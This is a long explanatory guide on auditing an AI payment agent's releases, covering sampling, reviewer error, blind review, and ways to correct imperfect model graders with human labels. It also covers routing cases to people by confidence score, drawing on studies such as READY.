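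### Giving large invoices more weight

So far, a false release of $50 has counted as much as one of $50,000. Auditors who care about the amount of money at risk often use *monetary-unit sampling*, which selects individual dollars at random instead of whole invoices. Reviewers then check every invoice that contains one of the selected dollars.

Suppose the 9,500 releases are worth $19 million. To choose about 300 for review, the company lists the invoices in random order, picks a random starting point, and then selects the invoice containing every 63,333rd dollar ($19 million divided by 300). A $20,000 invoice has a 32% chance of selection and a $200 invoice has a 0.3% chance, while either would have a 3% chance in an ordinary random sample. Reviewers will see every invoice above $63,333.

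If ten of the 100 chairs never arrived, the company overpaid by $2,000, or 10% of the $20,000 invoice. The selected dollar represents an interval of $63,333, so the company adds 10% of that, about $6,300, to its estimate of total overpayments. For an invoice larger than the interval, it adds the actual overpayment. If none of the 300 selected dollars belongs to an invoice with an error, the company can be 95% confident that overpayments are less than about 1% of the total value, or $190,000.

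The original method assumes that all errors are overstatements and that no error is larger than the recorded amount, according to a National Academies report on statistics in auditing. Paying twice for the same chairs fits these assumptions, but paying $200 on a $20,000 invoice violates both, because the payment is too low by 99 times its own amount. Such a small payment would also rarely enter the sample. A fraudster who submits hundreds of $90 invoices would likely escape notice too. The company might therefore sample its large invoices by value and its small ones by number.

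CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* page shows that ranking problems by error rate can give a different order from ranking them by dollar amount. In fiscal year 2025, an estimated 24% of Medicare payments for medical equipment and supplies were improper, totaling $2.3 billion, compared with 6.7%, totaling $13.2 billion, for the largest group of institutions. A reviewer looking for the weakest checks would start with equipment, but one trying to recover the most money might start with the institutions.

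AUASB also says auditors may dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, after extra work to establish that it doesn't represent others. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or product line, auditors may decide to check every item with that feature. For example, if two of three false releases involve partial deliveries to the same warehouse, the company should probably investigate all of that warehouse's deliveries, in addition to its random sample.

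### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the reviewers are right, and a larger sample doesn't correct for their mistakes. According to an older standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a significant error.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of false releases and correctly pass 99% of the others. With a true error rate of 1%, they report an error rate of

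$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.89\%$$

This is nearly double the true rate, even though the reviewers are very accurate. In a sample of 300, they report about six errors, only half of them real. Choi and colleagues show how to correct the estimate if the reviewers' accuracy is known (the same correction works for a model grader, as the next section explains). But when errors are rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the assumed accuracy. If the reviewers pass 98.5% of correct releases rather than 99%, a reported rate of 1.89% implies a true rate of 0.44%.

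It is more practical to have a second person check the six reported errors before anyone counts them. This takes about an hour and should remove most of the false alarms. To find out how many errors the reviewers miss, the company can add invoices with known faults to their queue, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Giving reviewers more faults to find may also help them stay alert in a queue where 99% of the invoices are correct.

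The percentage of matching decisions can also overstate how well two reviewers agree. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people separately labelled errors in agents' run records, and 86.8% of their 714 paired decisions matched. But most of the possible errors were absent from most records, so many matches were likely by chance alone. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. A language model given the same task agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

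### Lawyers, models and 50 legal invoices

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with three groups of people at reviewing law firm invoices. Both the models and the people had to decide whether each invoice followed a client's billing guidelines, which banned practices such as lumping several tasks into one charge. The study used 50 invoices, some real and some synthetic, with 492 line items in total. A panel of nine experienced reviewers first judged every invoice, and their consensus became the answer key.

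| Reviewer | Agreement with the panel on invoices | Score on line items | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for each measure | 92% | 0.81 | 4 seconds |
| Weakest model for each measure | 82% | 0.52 | 21 seconds |
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 0.43 | 195 seconds |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 0.40 | 258 seconds |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 0.37 | 317 seconds |

(The line-item score is the F-score, which combines the share of violations a reviewer found with the share of its objections that were right.)

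Even the weakest model did better than the experienced lawyers, and today's models are far more capable than those in the study. However, the researchers work for Onit, a software vendor in this market, and the comparison favoured the models in some ways. The researchers repeatedly refined the models' prompts to improve accuracy, while the human reviewers had a single attempt and lacked the background they would normally have on each legal matter. The best models scored 92%, but on only 50 invoices, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

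One person's judgment matched that of the nine-person panel poorly, which is the more important result for a company that wants to label its own sample. If the panel is right, a single experienced lawyer would mislabel more than a quarter of the invoices. The panel's consensus may be reliable even though its individual members are not. The study describes the panel's agreement on invoices as strong, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, but alpha rises with the number of reviewers. For a panel of nine, this value implies an average correlation of only about 0.42 between any two reviewers.

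The panel members also disagreed about *why* a charge was wrong: their agreement on reasons was 0.33, measured by a version of κ for larger groups. Two reviewers could both object to a six-hour charge for "research and correspondence", one because it combines two tasks and the other because it seems excessive. A company that counts errors by cause should define the causes before the review starts.

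Whitehouse and colleagues also asked reviewers whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, considering factors such as the relationship with the law firm. On average, reviewers overruled about 20% of their own decisions, and their agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78%. More than half of that gain came from one of the 11 reviewers, whose agreement rose from 48% to 86%, while agreement fell for three others. The result is therefore weak evidence that discretion improves accuracy. The overruled decisions do show that "Does this break the rules?" and "Should we dispute it?" are different questions, and reviewers need to know which one they are answering.

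### When the policy is the problem

Careful reviewers sometimes disagree because a policy can be read in more than one way. Suppose the policy is to "release invoices within the 10% tolerance", and an invoice for chairs and desks is 4% over in total but 15% over on the desks. One reviewer applies the tolerance to the total and releases the invoice, while another applies it to each line and holds it.

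More labels don't settle which reading of an ambiguous instruction is right. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a version of this for labels that come from a language model. If an instruction has two possible readings and the labels don't depend on which one is intended, no amount of data can identify the right one. Suppose the two readings lead to different decisions on 4% of invoices. Any rule learned from such labels gets each of those invoices wrong under one reading or the other, so its error rate is at least 2% under one of them. The proof doesn't directly cover human reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to a team that has settled on one reading without asking the finance director.

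Reviewers also need a way to report that the policy is unclear. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can hide ambiguity completely when reviewers compare two answers, a setting where a label of "tie" can also mean that the case is ambiguous. Suppose reviewers must choose "right" or "wrong", and 60% choose "right". This could happen if every reviewer had a firm opinion, or if most found the case unclear and the rest split 60 to 40. The recorded choices are the same either way, but in the first case the company might train its reviewers, and in the second it should rewrite the policy.

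A company can therefore offer reviewers three labels: "right", "wrong" and "policy unclear". Someone with authority over the policy should decide the unclear cases and write down the rule, and reviewers should then relabel any earlier cases it affects. The company also needs a rule for missing documents. AUASB tells auditors to count an item as an error if they can't check it in any suitable way, and CMS counts a payment as an error if the provider doesn't send the medical records. This is reasonable as long as the company reports these cases separately from payments that were definitely wrong.

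### Keeping the agent's answer out of sight

Reviewers who see the agent's decision first may defer to it. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, a language model proposed labels for two of the datasets, and a researcher reviewed them, changing 8.4% in one and 4.0% in the other. The researchers didn't treat these low change rates as evidence that the labels were reliable, because the proposals could have influenced the reviewer. To assess reliability, they used other sets, of 200 and 400 items, that two coders had labelled.

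In a *blind review*, the reviewer gets the invoice, the order, the receipt and the current policy, but not the agent's decision, its note or the grader's verdict. Anyone who opens the payment system can see whether the company has already paid, so the company can copy sampled invoices into a separate queue that mixes releases with holds. Each reviewer records a decision and the evidence for it before seeing what the agent did. If the agent's note points to a document that the reviewer overlooked, the reviewer can change their decision, but the company should keep both versions.

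A company can also measure how much its reviewers defer to the agent. It could take 200 invoices the agent held and show reviewers the agent's decision for a random half of them. If reviewers release 30 of the 100 invoices when the decision is hidden but only 15 of the 100 when it is shown, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The company would then know that its usual override rate understates the number of false holds. Held invoices suit this test better than released ones, which contain too few errors for a difference to show.

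*Double review*, in which two people label the same case independently, would double the reviewing time for the 300 sampled releases from 50 hours to 100. The company could save time by assigning a second reviewer only to the reported errors and a random fifth of the rest. The second reviewer shouldn't know the first one's answer, and a third person can settle disagreements. The two reviewers could still agree on a wrong label if both learned the same outdated threshold.

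### What COSO asks of human review

Five associations of accountants and auditors sponsor COSO, which publishes a framework for companies' internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) applies that framework to language models and agents. It covers uses such as automated matching of invoices to purchase orders.

COSO asks companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk. The options range from redoing all the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions chosen by risk. People who can change the AI's settings shouldn't also approve its output. For automatically posted transactions, COSO recommends that staff periodically redo some of the matching by hand and check a new sample whenever someone changes the posting threshold. For forecasts and other matters of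 judgment, it asks for qualified reviewers and a record of their disagreements.

The guidance also distinguishes between checking the AI's work and relying on it. If the AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at its output, the company is relying on the AI. If the manager redoes the match for all or a sample of the entries and documents the result, the company is not relying on the AI. By this definition, a clerk who approves payments after reading only the agent's notes isn't providing an independent check. When a company relies on the AI for its financial reporting controls, COSO expects it to keep stronger evidence, including the model version, the reasons for its choice of sample and how staff resolved any exceptions.

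COSO doesn't prescribe a sample size or require random selection. A company could therefore choose COSO's option of sampling exceptions, review only the invoices the agent held, and learn nothing about the 9,500 it released. But the company must justify its choice of sample, so an auditor can reasonably ask why it left out the releases.

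## Correcting a model grader with a small human sample

People have carefully reviewed a random 300 of the hypothetical company's 9,500 releases, and a model grader has judged all 9,500 but makes mistakes. The company can combine the two sets of judgments in several ways, but when errors are rare, some of them are worse than using the human reviews alone.

### From flag rate to error rate

With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and 1% of releases false, the share the grader flags is

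$$0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 5.75\%$$

This is almost six times the true error rate. Grading more invoices wouldn't help, because the excess comes from false alarms rather than chance.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening in 1978. Let $p$ be the true share of false releases, $f$ the share the grader flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. Then

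$$f = ps + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-c) + p\,(s+c-1)$$

and solving for $p$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

$$p = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.0575 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.0075}{0.75} = 1\%$$

The grader would flag 5% of releases even if none were false, so the estimate depends entirely on the other 0.75 percentage points. A small mistake about specificity can wipe these out:

| Specificity the company assumes | Estimated error rate | Estimated false releases |
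|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.3% | 219 |
| 95% | 1.0% | 95 |
| 94% | −0.3% | −32 |

A human review could plausibly produce any of the three values, because a random sample of 300 contains about 297 correct releases, enough to measure specificity only to within about 2.5 percentage points. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to 1.4%.

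Negative estimates also turn up in research. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, then corrected the results for the checker's errors. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the checker's specificity was measured from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A company that rounded such a result up to zero would report that its agent made no errors, despite having learned almost nothing about the agent's error rate.

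### Youden's J

The denominator, $s + c - 1$, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags correct and false releases equally often. The company's grader has a J of 0.75. The formula divides any error in the numerator by J, so a one-point error in the specificity moves this grader's estimate by about 1.3 points. With a J of 0.1, the same error would move the estimate by about 10 points.

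A grader that approved every release would have a J of 0 and a κ of 0. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a similar case in an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people found 23 defects in them. With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or less at any assumed specificity, and the data put no limit on the true error rate.

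The underlying grader noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A company should therefore check that the number it is correcting comes from the grader's verdicts.

Even with a J of 0.75, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise on the company's sample than ignoring the grader and counting the errors reviewers found. If the 300 reviews supply both error rates, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 160 false releases, compared with 55 for the direct count. The company would need about 2,500 reviewed correct releases to estimate specificity precisely enough for the correction to match the direct count. The correction is more attractive when labels already exist, for example from planted faults and earlier reviews, because it then needs no new ones. But the error rates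 measured from those labels have to hold for the current agent's work.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human estimate and uses the grader only to adjust it:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{W}_{\text{all}} - \bar{W}_{\text{reviewed}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of reviewed releases that people found to be false, $\bar{W}$ is the share the grader flags, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If reviewers find three false releases in 300, $\bar{Y}$ is 1%. If the grader flags 21 of those 300, or 7%, but only 5.75% of all releases, the sample happens to contain more suspicious invoices than usual and the estimate should come down. With $\lambda = 0.14$, it becomes

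$$1\% + 0.14 \times (5.75\% - 7\%) = 0.825\%$$

or about 78 false releases.

The two flag rates are equal on average over many random samples, so adjusting with a fixed weight introduces no bias, no matter how poor the grader is. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey statisticians in the 1970s, who called it a difference estimator. The machine-learning name dates from 2023.

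The original version sets $\lambda$ to 1, which in this example would give −0.25%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that minimises the variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for it when verdicts are yes or no:

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{p(1-p)J}{f(1-f)} = \frac{0.0099 \times 0.75}{0.0575 \times 0.9425} \approx 0.14$$

As J approaches zero, so does the weight, and the estimate falls back on the human reviews. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, calibrated on the same random sample, turns out to be the same formula with $\lambda = 1/J$. This makes the methods easy to compare:

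| Weight on the grader | Standard error, in false releases |
|---|---|
| 0 (human reviews only) | 55 |
| 0.14 (the best weight) | 52 |
| 1 (original version) | 122 |
| 1.33 (Rogan–Gladen) | 161 |

Even the best weight reduces the variance by only about 10%, the same reduction as about 33 extra reviews, or five and a half hours of work, would give. The reduction equals $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. It is small here because 470 of the grader's 546 flags are false alarms, so an unusual number of flags in the sample mostly reflects an unusual number of false alarms.

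Raising the grader's sensitivity to 100% would increase the reduction to only 16%, while raising its specificity to 99% would increase it to 35%. For a company that wants its grader to save human labels, reducing false alarms is therefore the better first step.

Using the flags to choose which releases people review would help much more, because splitting the releases into 94 flagged and 206 unflagged cuts the variance by about 60%.

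After such a split, a yes-or-no flag can't provide any further adjustment, because every release within a group has the same verdict. A risk score from 0 to 100 could still help, since it varies within each group. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library, GLIDE, that combines the two approaches. GLIDE can also assign more of the human reviews to cases where the grader is least reliable.

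### How many labels a grader can save

A better grader would help more, but only up to a limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method of combining randomly drawn human labels with a grader's yes-or-no verdicts can do better than PPI++ with the best weight, which makes each human label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the grader. The paper also proves that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a grader can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many cases it grades.

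The payment agent shows where the half comes from. It makes 95 false releases in 9,500. If the grader also makes 95 mistakes, the best case is that they are all false alarms and it catches every false release. Half its flags are then wrong, and $\rho^2$ is just under 0.5. If its 95 mistakes were all missed false releases instead, it would never flag anything and would save no labels. The company's actual grader makes about 489 mistakes, five times as many as the agent.

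This makes good agents harder to evaluate with a fixed grader. If the agent improved until only 0.1% of its releases were false, the same grader would reduce the variance by about 1% instead of 10%.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings in labels on a general-knowledge test and on chatbot comparisons. The savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The earlier studies of prediction-powered inference they reviewed rarely found gains above 50%.

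The limit applies only to random sampling, so the 300 well-chosen reviews can still replace about 740 random ones. It also doesn't apply when checking a decision is substantially easier than making it. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could cut the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. Comparing an agent's claims with its run record might be easy enough to qualify, but repeating the whole three-way match probably wouldn't be.

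### Small samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turned simulations of small evaluations into practical guidance:

- Have people label at least 30 randomly chosen cases for each agent or version, and never fewer than 15.
- Aim for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about one and a half.
- Below 0.2, use the human labels alone or improve the grader.
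- Tune the grader on separate cases, because tuning it on the labelled ones makes it look more accurate than it is.

The company's grader has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.10, so by this guidance its verdicts aren't worth mixing into the estimate.

Thirty labels are also far too few when errors are this rare. A random sample of 30 releases has a 74% chance of containing no false ones, in which case both the human estimate and the best weight are zero. Even in a sample of 300 releases, where three are false and the grader flags 21 of the 300, the estimated weight could be anywhere from 0 to 0.14, depending on how many of the three false releases the grader caught.

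Arawjo recommends correcting a grader's scores even when the grader agrees closely with people. In one set of simulations, biased graders had a Cohen's κ of 0.81, which would usually count as excellent agreement. Yet tests on their raw verdicts found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

In a constructed example, a developer adds rules that make an AI interview coach write more plainly, and a grader that favours long answers scores 60 sessions with and without them. Its scores show no real difference (−0.08 points on a 25-point scale). After people label 15 sessions under each condition, the corrected difference is 1.43 points in favour of plain writing, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The grader's scores correlate strongly with the human ones, but its bias towards long answers cancels out the improvement in its scores.

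Intervals from small samples can also be too narrow. In simulations based on coding agents, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that PPI++ intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 89.5% of the time with 20 reviewed tasks and 94.4% with 160.

Another approach is to set bounds on the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates these two rates together with the error rate, choosing the values within the bounds that best explain all the human labels and all the grader's verdicts. The bounds could come from outside knowledge, but the paper's experiments use 75% intervals for each rate, calculated from the labelled sample.

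Setting these bounds lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set none. A version that grouped cases by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The bounds also add some bias. If they are wrong, more data won't remove the bias, and when failures are rare, most of it comes from wrong bounds on false alarms.

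For the payment company, 300 reviews would give only loose bounds on the error rate. If the grader flagged 15 of 297 correct releases, the 75% interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 4% to 7%. With a flag rate of 5.75% and a sensitivity of 80%, the error rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%. Most of the information about the error rate would still come from the false releases that reviewers found.

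### One calibration for two agents

*Calibration* means measuring a grader's error rates on labelled cases. A company that replaces its agent but keeps the same grader can safely reuse the old calibration only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both agents' work.

Fiedler tested whether a grader's error rates on one model's answers can be used to correct its scores for another model, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two graders judged the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the shared calibration, Fiedler measured the graders' error rates only on Qwen's answers, as a company would if it had labels only for its existing agent. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimated difference, with 95% intervals in brackets.

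| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared calibration reversed the sign of the comparison and produced a larger error than the raw verdicts, and the true difference fell well outside its intervals. Both graders rejected about a quarter of Gemma's right answers but almost none of Qwen's. Applying the graders' error rates on Qwen to Gemma treated those rejections as evidence of wrong answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, this lowered the estimate of Gemma's accuracy to 24%, when the true figure was 77%. PPI++ got the direction right but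 overestimated the difference.

In biology, the graders' J differed clearly between the two models, so an evaluator would have had reason not to share a calibration between them. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J separately for each model, but doesn't treat similar values as proof that sharing a calibration is safe.

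A much smaller change would mislead the payment company. Suppose a new version of its agent also makes 1% false releases but words its notes differently, and the grader's specificity on its work is 94% instead of 95%. The grader flags 6.74% of its releases, and the old calibration gives an estimated error rate of 2.3%, more than twice that of the old version.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that graders' error rates did change from one version of a coding agent to the next. Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, and its intervals allow for the uncertainty in those rates. But none of the labelled pairs had two human-written comments, and the study acknowledges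 that it assumed, without testing, that the same rates applied to such pairs.

Separate calibrations avoid the assumption but need more labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labelled cases for each of two conditions were too few to show which condition did better after correction. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes correcting a grader's results for an agent only where the calibration covers that agent, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values.

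To compare two versions of its agent, the company may do better to have people label the invoices on which the versions disagree, which requires no calibration. To track the error rate, it has to keep drawing some releases at random for human review. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar requirement for ranking language models. A better grader reduces the random human sampling needed for a reliable ranking, but can't eliminate it as long as the grader is imperfect.

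## Deciding which cases the agent may finish alone

To decide whether today's invoice for 100 chairs may go out unchecked, the company needs a *routing signal*, a number available at decision time that determines whether a case goes to a person. This signal could be the agent's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated runs, or a grader's risk score.

### From a score to a rule

The simplest rule is a threshold. The agent finishes any case that scores at or above it, and people decide the rest. The share of cases that the agent and the reviewers together get right is

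$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases the agent finishes alone, $a$ is its success rate on those cases, and $h$ is the reviewers' success rate on the others.

Suppose the hypothetical company runs its model grader on the month's 9,500 releases before the money leaves. As before, the grader flags 546 of them, including 76 of the 95 false ones. The other 8,954 go out unchecked with 19 errors, so $c$ is 94.3% and $a$ is 99.8%. People review the 546, which takes 91 hours. If they catch 90% of the false releases and wrongly hold 1% of the correct ones, they make about 12 mistakes. Then $h$ is 97.7%, and

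$$R = 0.943 \times 0.998 + 0.057 \times 0.977 \approx 99.7\%$$

Errors fall from 95 to 31. This depends heavily on the reviewers:

| Reviewers' success rate ($h$) | Errors among 546 reviewed | Errors in total | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 19 | 99.8% |
| 97.7% | 12 | 31 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 55 | 74 | 99.2% |
| 86.1% | 76 | 95 | 99.0% |
| 80% | 109 | 128 | 98.7% |

Clerks who approve every flagged release without reading it will be right 86.1% of the time, because that share of the releases was correct. The company would pay for 91 hours of review and still have the same 95 errors. If clerks are right only 80% of the time, review adds errors, although some of the errors must be false holds, which cost less than false releases.

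$h$ is the reviewers' success rate on the cases they receive, which are probably harder than average. It can also change when the company moves the threshold. A clerk who judges 99% of ordinary invoices correctly may do much worse on doubtful ones, so the company should measure $h$ on the cases sent to reviewers, for example by having a second person recheck some of them.

### Error rate against share accepted

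*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of letting a system decline cases back to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to balance the harm from errors against the harm from declining. Raising the threshold for accepting a case leaves fewer cases to the agent and, if the signal predicts errors, lowers the error rate among them. A graph of that error rate against the share of cases accepted is called a *risk–coverage curve*.

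Suppose the company's grader also gives each release a score, and a labelled sample suggests these figures:

| Releases the agent finishes | Share accepted | False releases among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 100% | 95 | 1.00% |
| 8,954 | 94% | 19 | 0.21% |
| 7,600 | 80% | 15 | 0.20% |
| 4,750 | 50% | 9 | 0.19% |

The first 546 reviews include 76 false releases, but the next 1,354 include only four. The grader gives the remaining errors, such as the consultant's bill for 100 hours, the same scores as correct releases because they look normal to it. A signal unrelated to correctness would leave the error rate at 1% whatever share the company accepted.

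A company can also start from the error rate it will tolerate and find the largest share of cases it can let the agent finish alone. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) adds that a good rule should send human reviewers the cases the system would otherwise get wrong. That is hard when errors are rare, because most flagged cases are then false alarms.

A higher threshold isn't always worth the extra work. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent made 251 decisions alone at a score threshold of 0.5, and 250 were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the share of decisions it made alone from 69% to 44% and could have prevented at most one invalid decision. The scores were inaccurate as probabilities but ranked decisions well, which is enough for a fixed threshold to work.

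To take the size of the payment into account, the company needs real probabilities of error. Suppose a review costs $8 and would catch any error, and the company loses the whole payment if an error gets through. Review is then worthwhile if the probability of error is above 10% for an $80 invoice, or above 0.013% for a $60,000 one. The company would probably do better to review every invoice of the larger size than to trust a score to that precision.

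### Stated confidence as a signal

Asking an agent how confident it is is easy, but the answers are useful for some models and harmful for others, and a company needs labels to tell which. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) measured accuracy on the answers in which each model was most confident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all answers and 98.7% of its most confident 30%, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy barely changed with confidence. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all answers but only 11.3% of its most confident tenth, so a company that accepted only those would have accepted mostly wrong answers.

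Having the model check its own answer also has mixed results. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), when a small Qwen model's self-check was used to choose which 80% of its science answers to accept, 27.1% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 36.9% when a simpler score was used. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the self-check reduced the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but another simple score did better.

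In Mehta's experiment, agreement between runs predicted whether an answer was correct better than stated confidence did, and combining the two was no better than agreement alone. Requiring more runs to agree left more questions for people to handle. When GPT-5 answered only if all five runs agreed, it answered 48% of the questions and got 90.2% of those right.

### READY: 16 agents and 750 clinical audits

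*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a September study from the AI data company Scale AI, tested agents' stated confidence on tasks closer to office work. Sixteen agent systems each worked through 750 cases that involved auditing a patient's record, for instance to establish whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each case, the agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, answer "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and give its confidence as a percentage. The cases came with reference answers.

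The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. They chose each agent's threshold on the first half and tested it unchanged on the second. Testing on the same cases would have made each threshold look better than it was, because it had been chosen to fit them.

The main target was for the agent and its reviewers together to be right 76% of the time. To allow for luck in choosing the threshold, the researchers required 81% on the first half. No clinicians reviewed the cases the agents handed off. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of them right.

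Two agents had almost the same accuracy when working alone, but one needed much more human review:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
| Share sent to people, second half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated success of agent and reviewers | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| 95% lower bound on that success | 82.6% | 79.7% |

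The researchers calculated a 95% lower bound on the agent's accuracy from the cases it finished alone, then combined that bound with the assumed 90% for the remaining cases. An agent passed if the result was at least 76%. Sonnet's figures imply about 221 right answers out of 264, or 84%, and a lower bound of about 79.5%.

The formula also shows how much the confidence scores helped. If the company had sent randomly chosen cases to people, it would have had to send nearly half of them to reach the 81% used for choosing the threshold. Using Sonnet's confidence scores reduced that share by about two fifths, and using GPT-5.4's reduced it by about a fifth. Even so, Sonnet was wrong on roughly one in six of the cases it finished alone, and GPT-5.4 on more than one in five.

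The difference in how much review two agents need at a single target is partly accidental, because an agent that gives only a few different confidence values leaves only a few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence ranked answers better, but Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Sonnet still needed less review than GPT-5.4 in a fairer comparison. To reach an estimated 85% on the second half, Sonnet needed at least 29.6% review and GPT-5.4 at least 59.2%.

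Fifteen of the 16 agents passed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 sent just 10.9% of cases for review and had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. A threshold that barely meets a company's target on past cases is therefore likely to miss it on new ones.

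**The assumed success of human review.** With $h$ at 90%, no combination of agent and reviewers in the study could exceed 90%. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered $h$ to 80% and chose new thresholds, the average share of cases sent to review across all targets rose from 53% to 76%. At the 76% target, nine of the 16 agents could then pass only by sending every case to people. The study also reports the lowest $h$ at which each existing threshold would still pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. This figure is useful because a company can check whether its own reviewers reach it.

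The amount of review needed depends on how success is defined. About 22% of the runs had a serious fault in how the agent worked, though some of them still reached the right answer. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate from 53% to 70% and narrowed the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 at the 76% target from 9.6 points to 5.3.

**A rule based on the kind of case.** The researchers also tried sending people every answer of "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", whatever the agent's confidence. This needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% compared with 53.0%, because those answers were wrong about half the time. The researchers had expected it to waste review time. A payment company could also reasonably send every changed bank account to a person, but it would have to keep checking that this category is still risky, because a fixed rule can't adjust if the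 risk shifts to other kinds of cases.

### The standard that payments need

A 76% accuracy target would allow 2,280 wrong decisions among the company's 9,500 releases, but its agent makes only 95. The assumed 90% accuracy for human review is also too low for payments. If reviewers were right about 90% of a random sample of releases, sending them a set that was already 99% correct would make the results worse.

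A test of 375 cases is also too small. If the agent finished all 375 alone and got every one right, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy would be 99.2%, barely above what its releases achieve without any routing. Ruling out an error rate of 0.5% would require the 598 error-free reviews calculated earlier, and at the true error rate of 0.21%, only about 28% of samples of that size would contain no errors.

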